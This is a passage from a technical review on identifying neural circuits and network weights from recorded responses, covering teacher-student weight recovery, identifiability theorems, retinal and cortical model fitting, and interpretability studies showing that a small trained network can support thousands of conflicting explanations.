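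The winning program failed on a new pattern of motion and had the wrong internal connections. Lueckmann and colleagues then ran a second search in which they told the language model which connections exist and which populations depend on their own past activity, but not the strengths or signs of the connections. The table compares the two searches by their best programs and the medians of their top 50. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the connection error measures how much each unit's influence on every other unit differs from that in the true circuit.

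| Programs | Error, familiar patterns | Error, new pattern | Connection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without wiring | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Best with wiring | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Median of top 50 without wiring | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| Median of top 50 with wiring | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

Without the wiring, the program that best predicted familiar patterns was about 17 times worse on the new pattern than the median of the top 50. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend making accuracy on new kinds of stimuli the primary measure. Using that measure would have helped to avoid this program but would not have been enough to find the right connections. Among the top 50 programs without the wiring, the middle half had errors on the new pattern from 0.006 to 0.023, yet their connection errors ranged only from 7.55 to 7.73.

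The equations of the circuit suggest why prediction could not determine these connections. The activity $h$ of a late unit is an instantaneous function of the early units' activity $\mathbf{e}$, so $h_t=\Phi(\mathbf{e}_t)$ at every moment. Adding the term

$$m\,\big(h_t-\Phi(\mathbf{e}_t)\big)$$

to the rule that predicts $h_{t+1}$ therefore changes nothing, whatever the value of $m$, because the term is always zero in the recordings. With a nonzero $m$, the late unit appears to depend on its own past. More recordings of the undisturbed circuit, even with new stimuli, would not determine $m$. An experimenter could determine it by activating the late unit directly without changing the early ones. The extra activity would disappear by the next time step if $m=0$, but would shrink by only 10% per step if $m=0.9$.

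In the second search, the wiring information ruled out connections among the late units, so the winning program could not have included them. The search still had to find the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the early to the late pretectum, and those in the winning program closely matched the true pattern. After artificial activation, this program also came much closer to the true circuit's behaviour than the best program found without wiring information, with an average error at rest of 0.04 compared with 0.27.

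The connection error may exaggerate the difference between the searches, because Lueckmann and colleagues measured it with all 36 units equally active and no visual input. The recordings may contain few such states, in which case the error partly measures extrapolation.

### Allowing only a few features

As noted for the mouse twins, limiting each neuron's fit to $k$ features may separate candidates that get similar scores under ordinary regression. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) first used a sparsity penalty to select about $k$ model units for each neuron, then refitted those units' weights with a ridge penalty. They varied $k$ from 5 to 1,000.

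Suppose a neuron responds to feature $a$. One candidate has units for $a$ and $b$, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and another has units for $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Regression on both units of either candidate predicts the neuron perfectly. CKA can't distinguish the candidates either, because their responses differ only by a rotation. If regression can use only one unit ($k=1$), the correlation with the neuron is 1 for the first candidate and 0.71 for the second. If the second candidate spread $a$ equally over 100 uncorrelated units, regression on the best five would reach a correlation of only 0.22.

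Yerxa and colleagues applied the method to recordings of 102 neurons in macaque V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. It most clearly separated trained networks from a network with random weights. In V1, the random network came close to a conventionally trained AlexNet only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron. The usual score is therefore high partly because the regression can build a good predictor from many poor features.

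The correct model of these neurons is unknown, so the results do not show that sparse regression identifies the right architecture more often. The method also assumes that a good model represents features in single units, as the neurons do. If two training runs of one architecture divided the same features among their units differently, sparse regression could give the right architecture a low score. Han and colleagues' design could be used to test the method directly, for example by checking whether CORnet-S still beats the right candidate on ResNet18's responses when $k=5$.

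### Adding realistic noise

Noise shrinks the differences between candidates' correlations and makes them harder to measure. Suppose the right candidate has a correlation of 0.80 with a noiseless unit and a wrong one has 0.78. If noise multiplies both correlations by 0.7, the difference shrinks from 0.020 to 0.014. With 3,000 images, the standard error of each correlation rises from about 0.007 to 0.013. Averaging over many units would help, but noise also makes the regression weights less accurate.

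Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how noise affects the choice of model, using human behaviour rather than neurons. In their data, people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million of these choices by applying a matrix of weights to each network's final features. They then generated artificial choices from one fitted network at a time, with as much variability as real people show, and refitted all 20 networks to the artificial data.

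The network that generated the data predicted held-out choices best in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand training trials, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. Guessing would identify this network 5% of the time.

The errors were systematic, since one network often scored best on data that others had generated. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so differences in the number of weights do not explain the errors. Networks were hardest to recover when their features had to change most to match human choices. The fitting penalty may contribute to this, because it favours small changes. A network that generated the data after a large change needs that same change again when it is refitted, while another network may need a smaller change to fit the data.

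Less flexible fits identified the right network more often but predicted human choices less well. Choosing a fitting method by prediction accuracy alone therefore tends to favor one that is worse at telling networks apart. Avitan and Golan caution that the size of this trade-off could differ for neural recordings, which contain many continuous responses instead of one choice per trial.

Stimuli chosen to make the candidate models disagree may reduce the problem. In simulations with face images, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) found that such images recovered the right model more often than randomly sampled images did. DiMattina and Zhang used the same principle to compare additive and multiplicative neurons.

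### From known networks to brains

A real brain differs from these targets in its noise, and its true model is almost certainly missing from the candidates, so the highest score can only identify the least bad candidate. Avitan and Golan therefore regard success with known models as necessary but not sufficient. The results with convolutional networks and transformers suggest that the least bad candidate may not share the target's main operation.

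Preparing brain data also involves choices that do not arise with network activations. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) compared trained and untrained networks with brain scans of human V1 using representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA that correlates the differences between responses to images in the brain with those in the network. In one data set, the untrained network led by 0.116 when the analysis kept a response pattern common to all the images. It trailed by 0.009 after Leutenegger removed the differences in overall response strength between images. Ridge regression favoured the trained network in all eight people in that data set.

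Under ridge regression, a simple model of brightness and contrast scored higher than every network in both data sets. Ranking only the networks would have hidden this. Brain scans simulated from a known network, with realistic noise and a shared response pattern, would show which ways of preparing the data lead to the right candidate.

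## Recovering a known network's weights from its inputs and outputs

Picking the right architecture from a list of candidates still leaves every weight unknown. A *teacher-student test* checks whether fitting can recover the weights. A researcher trains one network, the *student*, to reproduce the responses of another, the *teacher*, whose weights are known, and then compares the two networks' weights. For many networks, unlimited noise-free responses would determine the teacher's weights up to trivial changes. Training a student with as many units as the teacher often gets stuck before it reaches these weights, but researchers have used larger students to recover teachers with up to 256 hidden units.

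### When responses determine the weights

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved a uniqueness theorem for networks with one hidden layer whose output curve is $\tanh$, an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to 1. If no hidden unit is superfluous, the responses to all stimuli determine the weights and biases up to reordering the hidden units and reversing signs. Signs can be reversed because

$$v\tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b) = (-v)\tanh(-\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}-b)$$

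A unit is superfluous if its outgoing weight is zero, if its output is constant, or if another unit gives the same output up to sign. Five hidden units have 120 orders and 32 sign patterns, so 3,840 settings of the weights describe the same network.

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to any number of layers and showed that the responses also determine the number of layers and units. The theorem has strict conditions. Every weight and bias must be nonzero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value. The ratio of the weights from one unit to two units in the next layer also must not equal any fraction with a denominator up to $100D^2$, where $D$ is the number of units in that next layer. For a layer of five units, this excludes denominators up to 2,500.

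Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, point out that the conditions require every unit to connect to every unit in the next layer. A sparse circuit such as the retina doesn't meet them.

Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. It extends the network's function to complex inputs. For a single input $t$, the output $\tanh(wt+b)$ becomes infinite at evenly spaced complex values of $t$, called poles, which lie in a row. Their spacing is $\pi/|w|$, which gives the weight up to its sign, and their offset gives the bias. In the next layer, infinitely many poles crowd around each of these points, so the number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers. The proof is not a practical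 method, because nobody can present a complex stimulus, and extending the function mathematically requires knowing the responses to real stimuli exactly.

Vlačić and Bölcskei replace Fefferman's conditions with a single one, that no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. Every uniqueness theorem needs this condition, since such *clones* can trade outgoing weight without changing the response. For some output curves it isn't enough. Their example is the clipped rectifier $\rho(u)$, which equals $u$ between 0 and 1 and is flat outside that range. For every $u$,

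$$\rho(u)-\tfrac12\rho(2u)-\tfrac12\rho(2u-1)=0$$

At $u=0.75$, for instance, the terms are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The three units therefore cancel even though they are not clones, so adding them to a network does not change its responses.

They also prove that some curves arbitrarily close to $\rho$ make every network without clones identifiable. This helps little in an experiment, because if such a curve stays within 0.001 of $\rho$, the combined output of the three units never exceeds 0.002, and detecting the units would take measurements of that precision. Structural identifiability can therefore depend on details of the output curve too small to measure.

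### Reversing the signs of rectified units

Rectified units can trade incoming for outgoing weight, as in the two-weight network, and they can also have a less obvious ambiguity. A rectifier is half a straight line plus half an absolute value, $\max(0,u)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12|u|$. Reversing the filter leaves the absolute value unchanged, so only the linear part differs:

$$\max(0,\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})-\max(0,-\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

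Suppose a network adds three rectified units with equal output weights and unit-length filters 120 degrees apart. The responses before and after reversing all three filters differ by $(\mathbf{k}_1+\mathbf{k}_2+\mathbf{k}_3)^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, which is zero because the filters add up to zero. For $\mathbf{k}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, the filter outputs are 3, 1.96 and $-4.96$. The original units respond with 3, 1.96 and 0, and the reversed units with 0, 0 and 4.96, so both sums are 4.96. The two networks respond identically to every stimulus, even though brightening the first pixel excites the first unit in the original network and darkening it excites that unit in the reversed one.

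Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) show in *Expand-and-Cluster* that the same ambiguity affects any output curve that is the sum of a linear and an even function, such as softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$. The ambiguity arises only when the filters, weighted by their output weights, add up to zero, which would be a coincidence in most networks. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem allows for such exceptions because it guarantees identifiability only for some weight settings.

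If a network also has direct linear connections from input to output, any hidden unit's filter can be reversed without changing the output, because the direct connections can supply the missing $\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. With 20 hidden units, about a million sign patterns therefore fit equally well.

### Why a student of the right size gets stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017) studied a case that seems as easy as possible in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. The teacher sums the outputs of $k$ rectified units with perpendicular, unit-length filters. The student has the same form, with every output weight fixed at 1. The stimuli are Gaussian white noise, and the loss is the expected squared error, as if the student had unlimited noise-free data.

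They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes and used a computer-assisted proof to confirm that runs had reached local minima and not merely slowed down. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a confirmed local minimum worse than the global minimum.

| Units in teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
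| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

They found no bad minima for students with fewer than six units or for students with at least two extra units, though they tested no student larger than 20 units. Luo, Wu and Lee (2018) prove in *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network* that every local minimum is global when there are two hidden units.

The bad minimum for six units resembles the sign ambiguity. Five of the student's filters lie close to five of the teacher's, but the sixth points about 140 degrees away from the remaining teacher filter. A reversed filter has the right absolute value but the wrong linear part, and the other five compensate by leaning towards the unmatched teacher filter. The six filters' components in that direction add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1. Turning the sixth filter round would eventually remove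 the error, but the loss would rise first. Similarly, if three filters about 120 degrees apart add up to a small vector instead of zero, the reversed filters no longer fit exactly, but a local minimum remains near them.

Based on the average losses that Safran and Shamir report, a student at one of these minima still explains about 97.5% of the variance in the teacher's responses with six units and about 99% with 20. In a recording from a real neuron, noise could easily hide the remaining error. With a noiseless teacher, any remaining error shows that the run failed, so restarting helps. If 6% of runs succeed, as with 20 units, 50 restarts have about a 95% chance of including at least one success.

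Safran and Shamir also prove that the minima persist when the stimuli have more dimensions than the teacher has units. They prove the same for nearly all teachers with random filters, if there are enough dimensions. Finite data can add minima. *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* proves that rectified networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many local minima on almost all practical data sets.

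### What the extra units do

Extra units give the student many more ways to match the teacher exactly, which makes the fit easier but the student harder to interpret. A student that fits perfectly may split one of the teacher's units into copies, as a model with too many subunits can. It may also contain two units with the same arbitrary filter and outgoing weights of 5 and $-5$, which cancel. A unit with no incoming weight adds a constant, which a bias in the next layer can remove. Two rectified units with opposite filters can add up to a linear function, since $\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u)=u$, and that function can correct for a reversed filter elsewhere.

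Someone reading the weights of only one student could therefore infer units that the teacher lacks. But Martinelli and colleagues argue that a perfect student must contain each of the teacher's hidden units at least once, up to sign and scale. The copies should therefore recur in every student, while the cancelling units can have any filter and should differ between students.

### Expand-and-Cluster

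Martinelli and colleagues' method, Expand-and-Cluster, uses this difference. It first briefly trains networks of increasing width to find a width that brings the loss close to zero. It then trains several student networks of that width from different random starts until their losses are as low as possible.

The next step pools the incoming weight vectors of all the students' first-layer units and groups similar ones by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest ones. If the output curve allows sign reversals, the method first gives all the vectors a common sign convention. For rectified units, it compares only directions, because the vectors' lengths are arbitrary. With ten students of 16 units each and a teacher of four, there are 160 vectors, and each teacher unit should produce a cluster of at least ten.

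The method discards clusters that are too small or whose vectors point in different directions. It merges each remaining cluster into a single unit by taking the vector from the student with the lowest loss. Where signs remain ambiguous, it also fits a linear correction. In a deeper network, the outputs of the recovered layer become the inputs for a new set of students, and the procedure repeats for the next layer. Finally, the method fine-tunes all the recovered weights together on the teacher's responses.

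Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 small teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden units and between 2 and 32 inputs. They designed the teachers to be difficult, with checkerboard-like response patterns. For one teacher with four hidden units and four inputs, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero loss, but the method recovered the teacher from students twice as large.

Using student networks four times the teacher's size, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teacher networks with an error at the limit of the computer's precision. It found the exact number of units for 111 of these and up to four extra for the other seven. Teachers with many hidden units per input were the hardest to recover, because even large students took too long to reach a low loss.

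They also recovered larger teachers trained to classify images of digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) or everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10). The table shows five of the 15 tests with one hidden layer. Each angle corresponds to the average cosine distance between the recovered and true weight vectors.

| Training images | Output curve | True units | Recovered units | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
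| MNIST | Softplus plus sigmoid | 256 | 258 | 1.2° |
| MNIST | Rectifier | 64 | 72 | 1.7° |
| FashionMNIST | Softplus | 64 | 82 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR10 | Softplus | 64 | 68 | 9.6° |
| CIFAR10 | Rectifier | 64 | 123 | 4.0° |

Random vectors with hundreds of weights would be close to 90 degrees apart, so even the largest of these errors is small. The number of recovered units is less reliable. It was more than 10% too high in five of the 15 tests, although the paper's abstract puts the excess below 10%. For the rectified CIFAR10 network, the method recovered nearly twice as many units as the teacher had. An investigator who treated every recovered unit as a component of the teacher would have misidentified many of them.

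The method also recovered a network with three hidden layers of 30 units, except that the recovered network had four extra units in its last hidden layer. It recovered a network trained on digits about as accurately from images of clothing as from images of digits. Martinelli and colleagues leave open how many stimuli are needed and which kinds work. They list noise, feedback and unrecorded units as obstacles to using the method on brains. The students also had the teacher's output curve and its exact graded outputs, whereas an experimenter has spike counts and has to guess the curve.

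### Using what is known about a circuit

Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, used anatomy to restrict the student instead of adding units to it. They simulated circuits modelled on the retina, with a fixed first layer representing photoreceptors and bipolar cells, a second layer representing amacrine cells, and an output representing ganglion cells. The simplest circuit had 36 nonzero connections, all from one layer to the next. Three others had 96, including some that ran directly from the first layer to the output.

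The students had between 325 and 4,219 free weights. Bagherian and colleagues set a connection to zero if anatomy made it implausible, and fixed the sign of every other weight according to whether the synapse would be excitatory or inhibitory. A sparsity penalty favoured circuits with few connections. They measured success by comparing the true weights $\mathbf{w}$ with the fitted weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$:

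$$R = \frac{2\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{w}}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2+\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}\rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 only if all the weights are right. Weights with the correct pattern but twice the correct size would score 0.8.

With about 500 free weights and enough data, the scores reached at least 0.9 for all four circuits. The simplest circuit scored well regardless of how many free weights the student had, but the circuits with direct connections needed the tighter restrictions. In further tests on the simplest circuit and one with direct connections, removing the sparsity penalty harmed recovery only in the circuit with direct connections. Removing the sign constraints made recovery fail in both.

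When there are direct connections, knowing that the filters have no negative weights resolves the ambiguity of rectified units, because it rules out the reversed filters. Bagherian and colleagues prove that, for one hidden layer with direct connections, this constraint is enough to identify the weights up to reordering and rescaling, as long as every hidden unit is connected to both the input and the output and no two filters are parallel.

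The paper's abstract calls the sign constraint necessary, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. The evidence for necessity is that fits without the constraint failed. In the simplest circuit, which has no direct connections to compensate for a sign reversal, local minima could also explain the failure. The theorem also requires negative inputs to the hidden layer, which a layer of rectifying bipolar cells would not provide.

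The choice of stimuli mattered when data were scarce. For the simplest circuit, reaching a score of 0.9 took about 400 random checkerboard images or about 630 photographs. With plenty of data, the two worked about equally well.

Bagherian and colleagues then considered four possible circuits for the mouse's alpha ganglion cells, and built a student with 417 free weights that contained every component of the four. In simulations, the student identified the correct circuit every time. When they fitted it to recordings from 14 cells of one alpha type, every fit gave a hybrid of the candidates. The hybrid included the inhibitory pathway that earlier experiments had found, plus a linear excitatory pathway that nobody had reported. Fits to three other types of alpha cell gave the same hybrid with different weights.

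The new pathway might be real, or it might appear because the student uses every available component to compensate for adaptation or other features that the model lacks. Fitting the student to a simulated circuit that adapts but has only the inhibitory pathway would show whether such a mismatch can produce the hybrid.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

An unrecorded neuron that drives two recorded ones can make them look connected when they are not, as in the earlier example of tuning and coupling. If its signal reaches one of them a step before the other, a student with only the recorded neurons would fit the delay as a connection from the first to the second.

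Bellec, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in larger networks in *Fitting summary statistics of neural data with a differentiable spiking network simulator*. They built a teacher network of 69 spiking neurons by fitting it to recordings from monkey V1. When a student network had access to the spikes of all 69 neurons, about 40 minutes of simulated data were enough for maximum likelihood to recover the teacher's connections well.

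Bellec and colleagues then built a teacher with 500 neurons and gave the students the spikes of only 69. Students that contained just those 69 neurons failed to recover the connections among them. When fitted by maximum likelihood alone, they also overestimated the *noise correlations*, which measure how much two neurons' responses vary together across repeats of a stimulus. Adding loss terms that penalize differences between simulated and recorded activity let the students reproduce the noise correlations with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but their connections still bore little relation to the teacher's.

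Students that also contained 431 unrecorded neurons recovered the connections much better. With the same terms in the loss, their noise correlations again had an average $R^2$ of 0.95, but the connections among the 69 recorded neurons now had an $R^2$ of 0.63. A close match to the noise correlations therefore did not guarantee that a student had recovered the connections well.

The student did not need the same number of unrecorded neurons as the teacher. Adding ten was enough to avoid the worst of the failure, and adding more improved the inferred connections further. However, these students used the same spiking equations as the teacher, and no one can be sure that a model of real cortex has the right equations.

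## Explaining a trained unit when every weight can be read

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute any unit's response to any stimulus exactly. Some units have the form of a standard neuron model, so their weights show what a correct fit should find. But the weights do not always determine a single explanation of the network. Researchers have found thousands of conflicting explanations for a network with only six hidden units.

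### When a unit is exactly a cascade

If no pooling or normalization comes between the first two layers of a convolutional network, a rectified unit in the second layer responds with

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{p} w_{cp}\max\big(0,\;\mathbf{k}_c^{\top}\mathbf{x}_p+b_c\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_p$ is the image patch at position $p$, $\mathbf{k}_c$ and $b_c$ are the filter and bias of channel $c$, $w_{cp}$ is the unit's weight on that channel at that position, and $b$ is the unit's bias. The unit is exactly a two-stage cascade for every stimulus, with one subunit for each channel at each position.

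The cascade can be much larger than the ones researchers fit to neurons. If the first layer has 64 channels with 3 by 3 pixel filters, and the second-layer unit receives input from a 3 by 3 block of positions, the unit has 576 subunits within a patch of 25 pixels. The retinal fits usually found four to six. Many of the 576 filters must overlap heavily, so a small fitted model would have to merge them. Some weights are also usually negative, which many subunit methods do not allow.

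AlexNet's second-layer units are not exact cascades, because AlexNet normalizes and pools the first layer's outputs. Max pooling passes on only the largest output among neighbouring positions. If two outputs $u$ and $v$ are both positive,

$$\max(u,v) = v+\max(0,\,u-v)$$

A cascade can reproduce this only with a subunit whose filter is the difference between two shifted copies of a channel, and no channel has that filter.

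AlexNet's normalization is useful in a different way, because it gives the normalization model a known target. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, give the formula, which with its default constants is

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i}{\big(2+10^{-4}\sum_j a_j^{2}\big)^{0.75}}$$

where $a_i$ is the rectified output of channel $i$ and the sum covers five neighbouring channels at the same position, including $i$. An analyst could check whether a fit finds these five channels and gives them equal weights. The curve's shape would cause trouble, however. If only one channel is active, its normalized output peaks at about 52 when $a_i=200$ and falls to 46 when $a_i=400$, while the formula for V1 levels off.

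### A proposed test of the standard models

The test described here is a proposal, not a published experiment. The closest published work, *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"* (2017), compared deep-learning methods with classical ones on ground-truth models, but not on units of a trained network.

The investigator would choose second-layer units that are exact cascades, record their responses to white noise and to natural images, and use only these responses to fit an LN model, an energy model, a subunit model and a normalization model to each unit. The investigator would then test each model's predictions on held-out stimuli, both of the kind used for fitting and of the other kind, and compare the fitted filters with the real channels. For the energy model, the investigator would compare the planes spanned by the filters, since the individual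 filters are arbitrary.

In the third comparison, the investigator removes one of the network's channels, measures how the unit's response to each image changes, and checks whether removing the matching part of the fitted model produces the same changes.

Suppose a unit adds the rectified outputs of four channels that have the same striped filter at four phases, a quarter of a cycle apart. If the first two filters have outputs $u$ and $v$, the other two have outputs $-u$ and $-v$, and without biases the unit's response is $|u|+|v|$. For Gaussian white noise, an LN model with one filter and the best possible output curve explains 50% of the variance in its response. The table compares the unit with an energy model that also has its best output curve, before and after one part of each is removed. The part removed is the channel that responds to positive $u$ in the unit, and the squared filter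 for $u$ in the energy model.

| | Variance explained | Intact, $(u,v)=(3,4)$ or $(-3,4)$ | After removal, $(3,4)$ | After removal, $(-3,4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real unit | | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Energy model | 96% | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The energy model predicts the intact unit very well, but it wrongly predicts that removing the channel causes the same drop for both signs of $u$. In the real unit, removing the channel has an effect only when $u$ is positive. A subunit model with the four correct filters would match every value.

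These units can also expose false positives. They contain no division, so if fitting a normalization model to one yields a pool of suppressive channels, that pool probably reflects negative weights rather than division.

The measured effect of removing a channel can depend on how it is removed. If a channel's average output is 2 and its weight is 0.5, setting its output to zero lowers the unit's drive by 1 on average, which may silence the unit. Replacing the output with its average leaves the average drive unchanged. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work showing that scores based on removing components are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices like this one, so an investigator should report results from both methods.

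### Neurophysiology applied to network units

Researchers have used the methods of neurophysiology on network units before, mainly to compare the units with neurons. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet with 362 stimuli from V4 experiments, consisting of 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each. They fitted each unit's responses with a model of V4 neurons that multiplies two bell curves, one for how sharply part of a shape's outline bends and one for where on the outline that part lies.

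The model fitted many units well. For one second-layer unit, which preferred shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a well-fitted V4 neuron. In an untrained network, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, so the architecture alone does not explain the good fits. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07, so the model was not flexible enough to fit any set of responses.

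These controls support the description of the units' tuning, but they do not show how the units produce it. The fitted angle and curvature do not correspond to any particular weights. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares two models of V4, only one of which has an intermediate stage that computes the direction of curvature. Their median correlations with the recorded responses were nonetheless similar, at 0.72 and 0.71 in training and 0.57 and 0.60 in testing. In AlexNet, an investigator could determine whether such a stage exists by examining the intermediate layers.

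Neurons in V2, unlike those in V1, respond more to synthetic textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies. Laskar and colleagues ran the same comparison on AlexNet and recorded its activity after each operation in the second layer, which an experimenter cannot do in a V2 neuron. The match with V2 first appeared after rectification, improved after pooling and changed little after normalization.

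### Finding what a unit ignores

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that searching for the image that most strongly activates a unit can miss an important part of the unit's function. They simulated a complex cell that pools simple cells with different phases. Its response to stripes stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase but was slightly stronger at one. In four of six runs, the search for the best image ended at that phase, which made the complex cell look like a simple cell.

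They therefore searched for a whole set of images $\mathbf{x}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{x}_n$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i y_i + \alpha\sum_i \log P(\mathbf{x}_i) + \lambda\min_{i,j} d(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)$$

where $y_i$ is the unit's response to image $i$, $P$ measures how natural the image looks, and $d$ is the distance between two images in the features of the preceding layer. The last term pushes the two most similar images apart. Using the average distance instead would put half the images for an energy cell at one phase and half at the opposite phase, leaving out everything in between.

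In one layer of the image classifier VGG-19, all 256 units were more invariant than units in the same network with random weights. The search could increase the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 while keeping responses above 90% of the maximum. Some units responded to a texture wherever its stripes or grid lines fell. ResNet-50, although trained on the same task, showed far less of this phase invariance in its corresponding layers.

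A unit's phase invariance is not enough to identify its mechanism. VGG-19 has rectifiers and max pooling but no squaring, so its phase-invariant units cannot be exact energy models. The response of the four-channel unit in the proposed test varies between 71% and 100% of its maximum as a grating slides sideways. With eight evenly spaced phases, the response would stay above 92% of its maximum, and the unit would be harder to distinguish from an energy model.

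### Curve detectors and a hand-built replacement

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) combined many methods to study ten units of InceptionV1, another image classifier. They found the images that activated the units most, rotated natural images to measure tuning curves, and drew curves with different radii and orientations. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and some drawings raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. But tiny changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so a smooth tuning curve leaves out part of a unit's behaviour.

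*Curve Circuits* (2021) used a trained network's weights to work out how it builds curve detectors from lines and edges. It then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same algorithm. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

This shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the tuning. The original units may also do other things, and the hand-built version was less robust to colours and textures. A stricter test is to replace the original units in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones and measure how the network's classifications change.

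Individual units may also be the wrong parts to explain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. This revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. It also split some units that respond to several unrelated things into features with more consistent meanings.

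The first curve study took months for ten units. Compressing a network before studying it may make such work more practical. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes how researchers reduced a V4 model from 60 million parameters to about 12,000 with comparable accuracy. They could then examine how the compact models work.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

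In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether complete access to a network leads to a single explanation of it. They trained small networks on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to include an algorithm made of logic gates and identify the parts of the network that carry out each gate.

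They tested two strategies. *Where-then-what* first looks for a *circuit*, a subset of units and connections that still gives the correct outputs when everything else is removed. The analyst then assigns each unit in the circuit a logic gate that agrees with its activity. *What-then-where* starts with an algorithm and looks for units that represent its intermediate values. To test a match, the analyst replaces a unit's activity with its activity for a different input. The output should change as it would if the corresponding value in the algorithm had changed.

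For an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, the first strategy found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total. The second strategy, tested with only two candidate algorithms, found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and network, including matches for both algorithms. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

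As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four functions.

### Why the weights do not settle the question

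Two explanations can fit the same weights. Suppose, for example, that a network with inputs $a$ and $b$ has two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,a+b)$ and $h_2=\max(0,2a+2b-1)$, and its output is $3h_1-2h_2$.

| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If an analyst counts $h_1$ as on when it is at least 1 and $h_2$ as on when it is at least 3, then $h_1$ is an OR gate, $h_2$ is an AND gate, and the network computes "OR but not AND". If the analyst instead sets the thresholds at 2 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$, the two gates swap places. Both interpretations agree with all the activity in the table. The analyst has to choose the thresholds because the weights determine only the units' values.

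An intervention can rule out the second interpretation. Suppose one input is 1, and the analyst raises $h_1$ from 1 to 2, the value it takes when both inputs are 1. The output rises to 4, which still counts as 1 if the cutoff is 0.5. This matches the first interpretation, which predicts no change because the OR gate was already on. The second incorrectly predicts that the output will fall to 0 because the AND gate has turned on.

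All 159 matches in Méloux and colleagues' networks passed an intervention test, so interventions did not remove all the ambiguity. One reason is that an explanation can pass without accounting for the units it leaves out.

Redundant pathways cause a similar problem for circuits. If pathways A and B can each produce a behaviour on their own, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both reproduce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that interventions on single components restore a unique answer in this case. Removing A from the full network does not stop the behaviour, which contradicts the explanation that only A produces it.

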